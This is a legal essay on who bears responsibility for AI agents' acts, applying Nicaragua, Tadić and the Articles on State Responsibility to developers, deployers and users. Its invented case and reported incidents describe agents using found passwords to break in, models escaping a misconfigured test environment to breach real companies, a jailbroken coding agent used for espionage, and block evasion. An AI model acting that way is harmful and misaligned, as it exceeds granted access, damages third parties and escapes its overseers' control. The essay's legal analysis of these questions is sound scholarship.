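# Who answers for what an AI agent does: applying state-responsibility tests to developers, deployers and users

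## What attribution means and why AI agents raise the question

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a company's payment system, without a person approving each step. An agent cannot answer for the harm it causes, because it is not a legal person, it owns nothing, and a court cannot order it to pay. The people or companies that developed, deployed or used it have to answer instead. There are often several of them, and often none of them ordered the harmful act.

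International law has dealt with a similar situation for more than a century. Armed groups, hackers and private companies do harm abroad after a state has paid them, armed them or left them alone. In law, *attribution* means treating one actor's conduct as another's, and international courts have developed several tests for when to attribute conduct to a state. They have also developed a separate doctrine, due diligence, for states that fail to take reasonable steps against harm by others. Both the tests and the doctrine look useful for working out who answers for an AI agent.

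### Who has a hand in what an AI agent does

In an invented case, a market-research firm offers its clients an AI agent that collects prices from the web. One client, a furniture shop, asks for a wholesaler's complete trade prices by Friday. The wholesaler keeps those prices behind a login. The AI agent finds a working password in a public code repository, logs in, and sends so many queries that the wholesaler's ordering system goes down for a day.

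The *developer* is the company that trained the model the AI agent runs on. It chose the training data and the behaviour to reward, which affects how persistently the model tries to get around obstacles and what it refuses to do. It also decided how much testing was enough before release. If it runs the model on its own servers, it can usually also watch for abuse and cut a customer off. The *deployer*, here the market-research firm, wrote the standing instructions, picked the tools, granted the permissions and decided which actions need a person's approval. It can normally shut the whole service down. The *user*, here the furniture shop, set the task and the deadline, and could perhaps have stopped this one run if anyone had been watching. These three, together with the tool suppliers and server hosts, make up the AI supply chain.

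The shop can truthfully say it asked for prices and did not ask for a break-in. The firm can say it did not train the model to treat a password it came across as permission to log in. The developer can say it never gave this AI agent a command line and had never heard of the wholesaler.

In practice, a developer that sells its own AI agent is also the deployer, and a developer that publishes its model for anyone to download gives up most of its power to stop what others do with it. Design choices also affect how much influence each party has. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) distinguishes AI agents built as proxies, which copy their user's appetite for risk, from off-the-shelf tools, whose appetite for risk the developer sets or tightly limits. If a proxy takes a reckless gamble of the kind its user would have taken, the gamble looks much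 like the user's own, whereas one taken by an off-the-shelf tool looks more like the developer's.

### Attribution and breach

The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, wrote the standard text on when a state answers for a wrong, the *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), or Articles on State Responsibility. Courts and governments widely treat the Articles as stating customary law, although they are not a treaty. Under Article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

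Attribution settles whose act it was and leaves open whether the act was lawful. The International Law Commission deliberately left the content of states' obligations to other rules, including whether a breach requires intent, carelessness or actual damage. Anyone who applies the Articles to AI agents therefore still has to identify a rule that the act broke. In the price-collecting case, a court might accept that the break-in was the firm's act and still have to decide which law the firm broke. Laws against computer intrusion generally require intent, and attributing the act to the firm does not show that anyone intended it.

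Attribution also differs from causation. The Commission's commentary bases attribution on criteria set by international law, not merely on a factual causal link. By training a model, a developer in some sense causes everything the model later does, but on this approach that alone would not make all those acts attributable to the developer.

A state can also answer for its own failure to act, even when the other party's act is not attributed to it. In the Commission's example, a host state does not answer, as such, for private individuals who seize an embassy, but it does answer if it fails to take the necessary steps to protect the embassy or regain control of it. The case over the 1979 seizure of the United States embassy in Tehran involved both kinds of responsibility. The International Court of Justice first held Iran responsible for its authorities' inaction. It then found that once Ayatollah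 Khomeini and other Iranian authorities had approved the occupation and decided to prolong it, the continuing occupation became an act of Iran.

In the invented case, the wholesaler could claim that the break-in was the firm's own act, or that the firm was careless in deploying an AI agent with those permissions. The firm could answer the second claim by showing that it took good precautions. That defence would work against the first claim only if the law the firm allegedly broke makes care or intent part of the wrong.

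### The Articles in outline

By default a state does not answer for private people. The Commission noted that international law could in theory attribute to a state the conduct of every citizen and company with a link to it. Lawyers avoid that approach partly to confine responsibility to what the state does as an organisation, and partly to recognise the autonomy of people who act on their own account. Five of the Articles matter most for AI agents:

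- Under Article 4, a state answers for the conduct of its organs, whatever their function and however junior the official.
- Under Article 5, it answers for bodies that are not organs but that its law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a security firm whose staff act as prison guards, when they act in that capacity.
- Under Article 7, it still answers when an organ or empowered body exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions, provided that body was acting in its official capacity.
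- Under Article 8, it answers for a person or group that in fact acts on its instructions, or under its direction or control, in carrying out the conduct.
- Under Article 11, it answers for conduct that it afterwards acknowledges and adopts as its own.

Whether a state is responsible for unauthorised conduct depends on which article applies. The state remains responsible when one of its organs disobeys orders, but often not when outsiders it merely instructed go beyond their mission. In the Commission's view, a state that gives outsiders lawful instructions does not generally take on the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully. An AI agent that overshoots its task could be treated either way, depending on whether it looks more like part of the deployer or an outside contractor. Courts have also disagreed about the meaning of "control" in Article 8. The International Court of Justice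 requires effective control of the particular operation, while the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal accepted overall control of an organised group. A group that depends completely on a state can also count as one of its organs.

### Why the comparison appeals, and where it breaks

A government that backs a militia supplies money, weapons and a general aim, then leaves the fighting to people it does not command hour by hour. A company that runs an AI agent similarly supplies computing power, tools, passwords and a goal, and leaves the steps to the software. Both delegate to avoid directing every act, so there may well be nobody who ordered a given act. International lawyers have argued for decades about what should count in place of an order, and the tests they propose range from very demanding to fairly loose.

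But the Commission expressly left the responsibility of non-state bodies outside the Articles, and no court has to apply them to a software company. Most published work on AI has stayed within that limit. Bérénice Boutin's *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* (2023) deals with armed forces that use AI. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes AI agents that refuse to violate a chosen treaty, but it covers only agents deployed by states, though it describes the question of private ones as critical. Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) likewise starts from wrongful acts that states commit with the help of AI. Applying the tests to a private developer, deployer or user is an argument by analogy, and it has to compete with the domestic law of negligence, employment and defective products, which already governs companies.

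Some of the reasons behind the rules do not carry over to AI agents either. International law keeps attribution narrow partly to respect the autonomy of private people. An AI agent has no comparable legal standing as a free actor, so a strict test taken from Article 8 would limit attribution without one of the main reasons for limiting it.

A militia can also bear responsibility of its own. Courts can try its members, and the Commission accepted that an insurrectional movement may itself be responsible under international law, for instance when its forces violate the laws of war. If a claim against the sponsoring state fails, the victim may therefore still have somebody to pursue. A victim can never pursue an AI agent, so if its conduct is not attributable to the developer, the deployer or the user, and none of them breached a duty of its own, the wholesaler bears the loss. A demanding attribution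 test is therefore harder on victims here than in the setting for which judges devised it.

### Does there have to be a human act?

The Commission's commentary on Article 2 creates a further difficulty, because it requires an act of the state to "involve some action or omission by a human being or group". This was uncontroversial in 2001, because a state is an abstraction and somebody has to act for it. But when an AI agent has chosen its own route to a goal, there may be no act to attribute under this requirement.

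On Boutin's strict reading, human conduct is a precondition of state responsibility, so a state is not responsible for harm that does not originate in any human action or omission. Boutin argues that states can still be responsible for what an AI system does, because one can trace it back to human choices, though not always those of the person at the controls. An air-defence system in automatic mode may leave its operator too little time and information to intervene meaningfully. The relevant conduct is then the decision to deploy and activate the system and to set the limits within which it fires. The same can hold where an operator formally approves each target but has no realistic way to assess the machine's recommendation. By analogy, the relevant conduct in the price-collecting case would be that of whoever at the firm allowed the AI agent to use new passwords without asking, rather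 than that of the shop, which only typed a request.

This reading is workable, but once the relevant conduct is the decision to deploy, "the firm broke in" becomes hard to tell apart from "the firm should not have deployed this", and the second is a claim about the firm's own failure. Boutin also allows that if a future system could evolve beyond human control, its link to a human might be too weak to support attribution.

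Others would attribute the machine's conduct directly to the state. In *Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction* (2022), Magda Pacholska suggests that if states ever field weapons that could change their own rules of operation beyond a set framework, it might be fairer to treat those weapons as legal agents of the state, much like its organs. According to the Asser Institute's *New publication* (2022), a notice of the article, Pacholska finds that existing military AI raises no unique issues in the law of state responsibility. *Treaty-Following AI* goes further and would attribute the acts of treaty-following AI agents to the states that deploy them, through an "evolutive" reading that lets the meaning of the Articles develop over time. Boutin considers a version of this under Article 8 and finds it problematic because it implies that AI systems are independent agents,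 which supports giving them legal personality. *Treaty-Following AI* replies that attribution does not require legal personality, which would be superfluous and possibly counterproductive.

The strict reading fits the text better. Article 8 covers a "person or group of persons", and the Commission explained that "person or entity" in Article 4 means any natural or legal person, which an AI agent is not. Direct attribution would therefore be a development of the law, and *Treaty-Following AI* presents it as one. But the Commission used the verb "involve", and an act can involve a human decision without a human choosing every step. The two camps will therefore agree about most cases in which someone knowingly put the system to work. The Commission's sentence does not bind companies, but a court or legislature borrowing the tests would still have to decide whether it was attributing the AI agent's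 act or a person's decision to let it act.

### The responsibility gap

Philosophers and lawyers speak of a "responsibility gap" when everyone involved in an outcome can rightly deny responsibility for it. Boutin cites a 2004 article by Andreas Matthias on machines that learn as an early work on the problem. The argument is roughly that it is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had some control over it or could have foreseen it. The operator of a learning system may have had neither, the developer is too far from the event, and the machine cannot take the blame. So nobody is responsible, even though people built and used the system. Clatterbuck and colleagues raise the same worry about AI agents with reckless attitudes to risk.

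The argument is weaker in law than in ethics, because the law sometimes imposes liability without fault. It also depends on a narrow idea of foresight. No developer could have predicted this particular password, but it is much easier to predict that a persistent model with a command line will sometimes use passwords it comes across.

Boutin denies that there is any responsibility gap for states. The relevant human conduct may move from operators to decision-makers, but the state is still responsible. This works partly because international law treats the state as a single legal person. The operator, the commander and the procurement official all act for the same state, so it matters little which of them made the decisive choice. In a private supply chain, different companies make those choices. Responsibility could move from the user who typed the request to the deployer who set the permissions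 or the developer who trained the model, and Boutin's answer gives no rule for choosing between them.

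## Effective control: responsibility for whoever directed the particular act

When several companies contributed to what an AI agent did, the effective control test attributes the act to whoever directed the particular operation in which it happened. A party that only paid for the operation, equipped it or hoped to gain from it is not responsible for the act, though it may be responsible for something else. The International Court of Justice developed the test in a case about a guerrilla war, in which the sponsor was heavily involved but had not ordered the crimes.

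### Nicaragua v. United States

In the early 1980s the United States backed the contras, armed groups fighting the Sandinista government of Nicaragua. Nicaragua sued, and in *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986) the International Court of Justice found that the United States had largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organised the FDN, one of the main contra forces. It also found that American advisers had at least collaborated closely in planning several FDN operations, and that the United States had supplied intelligence and aircraft for them. Nicaragua argued that this support made the contras' killings, torture and kidnappings of civilians acts of the United States.

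The Court disagreed. It held that even a "preponderant or decisive" American role in financing and training the contras, choosing their targets and planning their whole campaign was not enough by itself. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the contras committed the abuses. The judges reasoned that the contras could well have committed them without American control. The United States could, for example, have helped plan a raid on a fuel depot without deciding that the raiders would shoot their prisoners.

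The Court did attribute other attacks in the same war to the United States. Latin American operatives paid by the CIA had mined Nicaraguan harbours and raided oil installations, and American agents had helped plan and direct those attacks. Attribution therefore depended on the United States' role in each operation, and the closeness of the general relationship did not settle it.

The Court also considered a manual on psychological warfare that the CIA had given to the FDN. The manual discouraged indiscriminate violence against civilians, but it also raised the possibility that fighters might have to shoot people trying to leave a town, and it advised the "neutralization" of judges and officials after something resembling a trial. A congressional committee concluded that the manual was meant to moderate the contras' behaviour, that nobody at the CIA except its author had paid it much attention,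 and that negligence explained it better than any intent to break the law. The Court held the United States responsible for encouraging violations by distributing the manual, but found no basis for attributing to it any violations the contras then committed.

Those two findings are the best argument for the strict test. The United States lost most of the case. It had to answer for arming and training the contras, for the mines and for the manual, because it had done those things itself, but not for crimes that, on the evidence, other people had decided to commit. Under a strict test, each party can tell in advance what it will answer for, because its responsibility depends on its own decisions.

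The argument applies well to companies that supply general-purpose AI models. A developer may sell the same model to hospitals, law firms and fraudsters. If training and equipping were enough for attribution, every fraud committed with the model would be attributed to the developer, however careful it had been, and the fraudster could point to a richer party who shared responsibility. The strict test keeps the focus on the person who decided to commit the fraud. In 2007 the International Court of Justice confirmed its effective control test and rejected the looser overall control test that the Yugoslavia tribunal had adopted in the *Tadić* case.

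### Instructions, direction and control

Article 8 covers people who act "on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of" a state. The international lawyer Kubo Mačák argues in *Decoding Article 8 of the International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility* (2016) that instructions, direction and control are separate standards, and that meeting any one of them is sufficient to attribute the conduct to the state. Lawyers often treat the three as a single standard.

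Mačák's main evidence is the drafting history. In 1974 the Commission's rapporteur, Roberto Ago, proposed attributing to a state the conduct of people "acting on behalf of" it, which in practice meant people whom state organs had appointed to a particular task. In 1998 a later rapporteur, James Crawford, proposed the wording "on the instructions of, or under the direction and control of". He wanted to include covert operations, where an express order is very hard to prove. The Commission's drafting committee then changed the last "and" to "or" because it did not want to require both direction and control.

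Crawford's later book treats direction and control as one standard and says that courts do the same, although Mačák points out that it cites no cases for this. Antonio Cassese, a judge at the Yugoslavia tribunal, grouped direction with instructions, because both involve giving orders, and thought control a looser idea. The Commission's commentary supports both sides, since it calls the three terms alternatives but then uses "direction" and "control" as if they were synonyms. Mačák has the stronger textual argument, because the committee changed the word deliberately. But that change doesn't define "direction", and Mačák found that neither courts nor scholars had worked out what it means.

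Mačák treats instructions as the narrowest of the three. The state decides on an act and tells an outsider to carry it out, and the outsider is in fact subordinate to the state at that moment. A general call to patriotic hackers to attack the enemy is not enough, and neither is a shared goal. The state need not spell out every detail, but the instructions must show that it meant to authorise the unlawful conduct. A state that is deliberately vague risks the outsider reading its instructions in a way that makes the state responsible. When Ayatollah Khomeini urged Iranian students in 1979 to expand their attacks on the United States, the International Court of Justice did not treat the call as authority to seize the embassy.

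The outsider, not the state, is responsible for acts that go beyond the mission. In Mačák's example, a state hires a company to look for weaknesses in the state's own networks, and the company's employees use that access to attack another country.

Direction implies a continuing relationship in which the state guides people subordinate to it. The state may therefore answer for individual acts it never expressly ordered. Threats or inducements can be evidence of such a relationship. Mačák gives the example of Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges. Separate teams reportedly wrote parts of it, probably without knowing its overall purpose, and reports suggested that some were outside contractors. Guidance of that kind is more continuous than a single instruction but too distant to count as control.

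For control, the *Nicaragua* test applies. Mačák regards it as the law but calls it prohibitively strict for cyber operations.

### Prompts, system prompts and training

None of these authorities concerns a private AI supply chain, so what follows is an application by analogy.

A user's prompt is an instruction in almost the full sense, because the user decides on a task and the AI agent takes it on. Subordination is hard to prove between a government and a militia, but an AI agent is designed to be subordinate to its user. If a user tells an AI agent to break into a named company's server, the user is responsible for the break-in, even if the agent chose the method.

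Prompts that name only a goal are harder to assess. The furniture shop in the invented case asked only for the wholesaler's trade prices, so the break-in looks like the act of the security company's employees, who did something other than the job they were given. But if the shop knew that the prices were behind a login and that it had no account there, its silence about the method looks like the deliberate vagueness that Mačák warns about, because nobody could have carried out the request lawfully. The result depends on what the shop knew, which the wording of the prompt may not reveal.

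In the Commission's debates, as Mačák reports them, direction had to relate to the particular conduct, and general control was not enough. The deployer's standing instructions, known as the *system prompt*, and the permissions it grants together look like direction because they continue over time, they shape acts the deployer never hears about, and the AI agent is subordinate to whoever writes them. How closely they relate to a particular act depends on what they say. A system prompt that tells the agent to try any credentials it finds relates closely to the break-in. One that tells it to be persistent is a weaker basis for finding direction. Granting access to a command line with no guidance on its use is closer to giving the contras rifles. Permissions therefore count most when the deployer also indicates what they are for.

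Some deployers also require a person's approval before the AI agent takes risky steps. Whoever approves a step has control of that operation in the *Nicaragua* sense, at least if they understand what they are approving. A deployer that supervises more closely therefore becomes easier to hold responsible, which is an awkward result.

Training fits neither instructions nor direction well. The developer finishes most of it before the user's task exists, so it cannot be an instruction about that task. It somewhat resembles direction, because developers shape a model's behaviour by rewarding some outputs over others, and a reward is an inducement. But the developer offers that inducement in advance, with no particular operation in view. The nearest counterpart in *Nicaragua* is the training of the contras, which the Court held insufficient. One could object that a militiaman arrives with his own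 character and motives, whereas a model gets all its dispositions from training. That is a good reason to examine the developer's conduct closely, but it doesn't turn a general disposition into a decision about a particular wholesaler. The exception would be a developer that trained a model for a specific unlawful use.

A US appeals court has considered a similar question under domestic law. Perplexity makes a browser with a built-in AI Assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the Assistant off its site, then sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute. A district court granted Amazon an injunction in March 2026. It held that a user's consent did not replace Amazon's permission, according to the JOLT Digest, an online publication of Harvard's law and technology journal. In August, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth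 Circuit vacated the injunction because it thought Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity, rather than the user, had accessed its computers.

The facts were more evenly divided than that outcome suggests. The Assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating Amazon's site. The court said that the Assistant relies on both the user's direction and Perplexity's instructions (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *9th Circuit reverses injunction*, 2026). One point in Perplexity's favour was that its servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, because all the traffic went through the user's browser (Ropes & Gray, *Tool or Intruder*, 2026).

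Under Article 8 that route would matter much less. A company whose servers guide a shopping trip click by click would probably count as directing it, alongside the user who asked for the trip. Masnick (2026) recounts in *Ninth Circuit* that Perplexity also got around Amazon's block by leaving out the text string that would have identified its browser, a decision no shopper made. By analogy with the harbour mines, that evasion is Perplexity's own act even if each purchase is the user's.

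The ruling is a limited precedent. It came at a preliminary stage and depended on the statutory word "accesses", and the panel noted the limits of its holding, as Mealey's *9th Circuit Vacates Injunction In Amazon Suit Against Perplexity* (2026) reports.

### An easy case: GTG-1002

In November 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that a group had used its coding agent to spy on about thirty organisations. Anthropic called the group GTG-1002 and assessed that the Chinese state sponsored it. The group's human operators chose the targets, and the agent did most of the technical work by itself, including scanning networks, writing attack code and sorting stolen data. The operators decided when to move from scanning to breaking in, whether to use stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, and what data to take in the end.

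Under the effective control test, the operators are responsible for the intrusions. They gave instructions for each target and kept control of the most important steps, so it does not matter that software did most of the work by volume. Anthropic had trained the model and was running it on the operators' behalf, but it had not chosen any target, and the operators had falsely presented the work to the model as legitimate security testing. Whether China is responsible for the operators' conduct is a separate question, which a court would have to decide by applying the Articles as it would to any other hackers.

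### Is the power to stop an AI agent a form of control?

*Nicaragua* sets a strict test for attribution partly because a sponsor has only weak control over people in the field. *Treaty-Following AI* argues that states have much more control over their AI agents, enough to count as effective control. The state supplies the computing power an agent runs on and can stop it.

The argument relies on the *Tallinn Manual*, a guide to the international law of cyber operations that a group of experts wrote at the invitation of a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia. According to its second edition (2017), a state has effective control of an outsider's cyber operation when it determines how the operation is executed and what course it takes, and the outsider's activity is an integral part of the operation. The ability to cause the component activities and the ability to order those already under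 way to stop indicate such control. A state that runs an AI agent on its own machines seems to have both abilities. The agent needs computation for every step and stops at once when the supply ends, whereas the contras could fight on for a while without American money.

This is a real difference from a militia, and the conclusion is plausible for a state that also sets the AI agent's task, but mainly because it sets the task. Being able to stop an act is different from deciding that it should happen. The International Court of Justice drew a similar distinction in *Nicaragua*, when it considered whether the contras depended so heavily on the United States that they counted as part of it. Their dependence gave the United States a potential for control, but the question was how far the United States had used that potential. The *Tallinn Manual* fits this reading, since it lists the two abilities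 as part of determining the course of an operation, not as a substitute for it.

If the power to stop an act were enough for effective control, Anthropic would have had effective control of the GTG-1002 espionage campaign before it knew the campaign existed. It supplied the computing and could cut the operators off by banning their accounts, as it eventually did. The company that rented out the data centre could probably have stopped the campaign too. Several companies in a private supply chain can halt the same run, so the power to halt it doesn't distinguish between them.

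The deployer's power to switch off an agent also makes little difference unless an alarm reaches somebody who understands it and has time to act. An AI agent can find a password, log in and overload a server in minutes, often at night. The congressional committee similarly found that officers who should have reviewed the CIA's manual never did. Failing to monitor an agent may well be careless. If it is, the deployer is at fault for its own omission, and calling that omission "control" obscures the fault.

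Finally, a developer loses this power once it publishes a model's *weights*, the numbers produced by training, which anyone with suitable hardware can then use to run the model. According to a press report that the Court cited, the CIA tried to recall its manual after Congress learned of it. The CIA at least knew roughly who had the copies, while a developer that has published its weights often doesn't. It would be odd if publishing the weights freed that developer from responsibility that a more cautious competitor still bore.

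### The man with the hammer

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, supports the idea that responsibility follows direction. He spoke about AI agents at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026. Bolt (2026) quotes him most fully, in *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*. Ferguson promised to resist "anthropomorphizing" AI agents as things that break loose and have desires of their own. AI companies had announced that their systems escaped control, but Ferguson said the audit trails show that "they were instructed to go do things and they did it". He concluded that "the man who wielded the hammer ought to suffer the consequences of his conduct".

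People have summed this up as "liability follows the instruction", a phrase from Hennis's commentary *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (2026). Reuters took the remarks to be aimed at developers who instruct AI agents. Hennis observes that the logic applies to whoever gave the instruction, which at a company deploying an AI agent is often its own staff.

Ferguson has fairly consistently placed responsibility on the person who directs the harmful use. In 2024, as a commissioner, Ferguson dissented when the agency penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. Zweifel-Keegan recalls in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that the dissent objected to penalising the developer of a multipurpose tool for potential misuse by third parties. The agency later vacated its order against Rytr.

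The hammer comparison works for the joke Ferguson told in Austin, in which a man tells his computer to hack a website and is horrified when it does. The man specified the act, so he is responsible for it. The comparison works less well when a person specifies only a goal, because a hammer does not choose what to hit. If a company tells an AI agent to get the best score on a test and the agent breaks into somebody else's server to do so, the company instructed the agent, but nobody instructed the break-in. Ferguson's principle must then mean either that whoever sets a goal answers for whatever the tool does to reach it, which goes well beyond effective control, or that they answer only for what the instruction covered, so the principle makes nobody answerable for the break-in.

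The agency seems to recognise this. It has opened an investigation into several AI organisations, and according to Zweifel-Keegan the inquiry reportedly focuses on safety controls, the handling of consumers' data and incidents in which AI agents operated outside their test environments. A failure of safety controls is the company's own failure, so the agency could pursue it without finding anyone who ordered a break-in.

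### Acts that nobody ordered

The most serious objection to effective control is that it leaves nobody responsible for such acts. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real companies during security tests. Masnick explains that some of the prompts told the models they were inside a simulation, but a configuration error had left a way out, and the models treated what they found outside as part of the exercise. Anthropic was testing its own models, so there is little doubt about which company in the supply chain to examine. Somebody instructed the models to attack, but nobody meant them to attack those three companies. On Mačák's account, instructions count only if they show a will to authorise the unlawful conduct, so under the strict test the breaches are probably not Anthropic's acts.

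Defenders of the effective control test can reply that this is the right result, because people should not be held responsible for acts they did not direct, and misconfiguring a test is different from breaking into a competitor. Criminal law is broadly similar. Masnick reports a general view that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, whose AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face that same month, is likely to have violated the federal hacking statute, in part because it requires intentional access and no human decided to break in. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, similarly told a Senate subcommittee that hacking laws are badly suited to AI agents because those laws depend on a person's intent.

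The Morris worm case is at most a weak counterexample. In 1988 Robert Morris released a self-spreading program that took down parts of the early internet, and a court convicted him under the same statute although he had not meant to cause anything like that damage. But he had written the worm to enter other people's computers, so he directed the kind of act that occurred and was wrong about its scale. The furniture shop that asks for a price list, or the tester who believes the target is simulated, has not directed that kind of act.

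The reply is therefore persuasive as a rule about blame and punishment, but much weaker as a rule about who bears the loss, since a victim cannot seek compensation from the AI agent instead. In *Nicaragua*, a strict test of attribution did not leave the United States free to do as it liked, because international law already prohibited it from arming the rebels. No similar rule generally prohibits a company from giving an AI agent a command line and a vague goal. Unless the company owes the victim a separate duty of care, it benefits from being vague under a strict test, because the less it specifies, the more often the victim will bear the loss.

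## Overall control: responsibility for whoever organises and equips the agent

Under the overall control test, a company loses most of the benefit of keeping its instructions vague. A state is responsible under this test for what an organised group does if the state both supports the group and helps to organise, coordinate or plan its activity, whether or not anyone in the government ordered the act.

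The case for the test starts from what sponsors gain. A government that pays a militia's officers, arms its men and helps plan its campaigns gets much of what it would get from its own army. If it answered only for the acts it ordered, it could keep those benefits without answering for the militia's other crimes. Under the same rule, a company running a fleet of AI agents could benefit from their work without answering for harmful acts it hadn't ordered.

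### The Tadić appeal

The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) tried Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, for crimes in Bosnia in 1992. The trial judges acquitted him of "grave breaches" of the Geneva Conventions, a class of war crimes that exists only in international armed conflicts. The Yugoslav army had formally withdrawn from Bosnia on 19 May 1992, after which the war looked like a civil war between Bosnian Serb forces and the Bosnian government. When the prosecution appealed, ICTY (1999) had to decide whether the Bosnian Serb forces were still acting for the Yugoslav government in Belgrade. If they were, the war was international and the charges could stand.

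The laws of war refer to irregular forces that "belong" to a state, but they don't specify how much control that requires. The judges therefore turned to the law of state responsibility. The prosecution objected that *Nicaragua* was about the responsibility of a state, whereas this appeal was about the guilt of one man. The judges answered that both cases first require deciding when someone who holds no state office is acting for a state. They held that the conditions must logically be the same in both, a step that later became the main point of dispute.

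The judges then rejected effective control as a general rule, partly because they thought the rules on private conduct exist to stop states from using private people for jobs that officials may not do and then disowning them. A state already answers for its soldiers when they disobey orders. Otherwise it would hardly ever answer for looting, since soldiers who loot are always breaking some rule. The judges thought an organised group was similar enough to an army for the same reasoning to apply, because it has a chain of command and rules of its own, and its members normally conform to them. It also carries on a series of activities, so asking who ordered each one misses most of the group's relationship with the state.

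The judges also relied on earlier decisions. A claims commission had held Mexico responsible for a killing by an irregular auxiliary of its army, without asking whether anyone had ordered it. Another tribunal had held Iran responsible for revolutionary guards who forced Americans out of their house. The European Court of Human Rights had held Turkey responsible for the authorities in northern Cyprus, because its army had "effective overall control" of the area. A court in Düsseldorf had found that the Bosnian Serbs were fighting for Belgrade, which financed and equipped them and still employed some of their officers.

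Under the resulting test, a state must finance, train, equip or otherwise support the group, and must also help organise, coordinate or plan its military actions. Support alone is not enough. The judges noted that several states had given money and bases to the PLO and the ANC, and that even the governments fighting those movements had not held the supporting states responsible for the movements' acts. A state that meets both conditions is responsible even if it did not choose targets or plan each operation, and even if the group acted against its instructions. The judges applied this test and found that the Bosnian Serb army had acted for Belgrade.

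For a single person or an unorganised crowd, the judges kept the strict rule that the state must have given specific instructions for the act or publicly approved it afterwards. They explained the Tehran embassy case this way, in which the students at first acted for themselves.

The ICTY judges made one exception for individuals, which could matter a good deal for AI agents. Suppose a state hires a private detective to protect a foreign diplomat, and the detective seriously mistreats the diplomat instead. The task was lawful and nobody ordered the abuse, but the judges thought the state should be responsible, just as it is when an official exceeds his authority.

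### Why the International Court of Justice disagreed

In July 1995, the same Bosnian Serb army killed more than 7,000 Muslim men after taking Srebrenica. In the *Bosnian Genocide* case, the International Court of Justice (2007) held that the massacre was genocide and considered whether it was attributable to Belgrade.

Belgrade had given the Bosnian Serbs considerable military and financial support and paid some of their officers. The International Court of Justice accepted that they would have had far fewer options without that support. But it required proof of instructions or effective control for each operation in which the crimes occurred, and found none for Srebrenica. It read the evidence as showing that members of the Bosnian Serb army's main staff had decided on the killings without instructions from Belgrade. The Court therefore did not attribute the genocide to Serbia, but it held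 Serbia responsible for failing to prevent it.

In *The Nicaragua and Tadić Tests Revisited in Light of the ICJ Judgment*, Cassese (2007), one of the *Tadić* judges, sets out and disputes each of the Court's reasons for rejecting overall control.

The Court had confined *Tadić* to classifying conflicts, noting that the tribunal tried individuals and had not needed to rule on the responsibility of states. It said overall control might be a suitable test of whether a war is international, but saw no logical need to use the same test for state responsibility, because the two issues are very different. Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen had similarly argued in *Tadić* itself that the tribunal needed to know only whether Belgrade was using force through the Bosnian Serb army, and that a state can use force without breaking the laws of war.

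The Court also objected that overall control makes states answer for too much, because it reaches further than the instructions, direction or control that Article 8 requires. Genocide, for example, requires an intent to destroy a group, and the Court found that the killers at Srebrenica formed that intent only around 12 or 13 July. Nobody had conclusively shown that Belgrade knew of their decision at the time. Under overall control, a state that helped to plan the war in general could still have committed genocide through that decision.

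Cassese answers that the Court's reasoning is circular. In *Nicaragua* the Court announced the effective control test without citing any state practice. The International Law Commission then relied on *Nicaragua* when it drafted Article 8, and in 2007 the Court cited Article 8 as proof of customary law. Cassese adds that the Court showed only that the test for classifying a war could differ from the test for responsibility, not that it does.

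He also explains why individuals and groups should have different tests. A lone wrongdoer can easily claim to have been working for a government, so it makes sense to demand proof of an order. When a state supports a hierarchical group and helps plan its actions, the group is less likely to be acting on its own account. States also deal secretly with terrorist groups, so it would be virtually impossible to prove an instruction for each attack.

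The charge of circularity is fair, but the precedents for overall control are weaker than Cassese suggests. The legal scholar Marko Milanović, whom he answers in a footnote, argued that the case on Iran's revolutionary guards concerned a state that let private people exercise government powers, which requires no test of control. Cassese concedes that the Cyprus judges inferred control of the local authorities from control of the territory. The Düsseldorf court, like the tribunal in *Tadić*, was deciding whether a war was international. A better precedent is the 2004 *Ilaşcu* case, in which the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for the acts of separatists in Moldova whom Russia had armed and helped into power, though the judges were deciding which state had jurisdiction over the victims under a human rights treaty.

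Effective control is therefore the safer statement of the law between states. But Cassese's reasons for the looser test do not depend on whether that test is already customary law, so they still matter to a legislature or judge choosing a rule for companies.

### Who plans what an AI agent does

Neither court was considering software, so applying these tests to AI is again an analogy. A developer supplies the trained model and often the computing power, which would count in *Tadić* as training and equipping, and these are not enough for overall control. A deployer decides how the AI agents divide the work and what they report back, which is much closer to organising and coordinating. A user who sends one request usually does neither.

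The AI agent works out most of the detailed plan itself. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, describe its goals as the product of training, system prompts, user prompts and accumulated memories, which no human fully controls or observes. This is a problem for a test that depends on who made a particular plan, because there may be no such person. It matters less for overall control, since a sponsor need only take part in the general planning. Somebody at the deployer decided to run a price-collecting service, and somebody decided how hard its AI agents should try when a website turned them away.

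Suppose the market-research firm from the invented case runs twenty AI agents under a coordinating program, and one of them breaks into the wholesaler's system. If the twenty count as a group, the firm has organised and equipped it, so the break-in is the firm's act. This would be true even if the firm never mentioned passwords, so it could not avoid responsibility by keeping its instructions vague.

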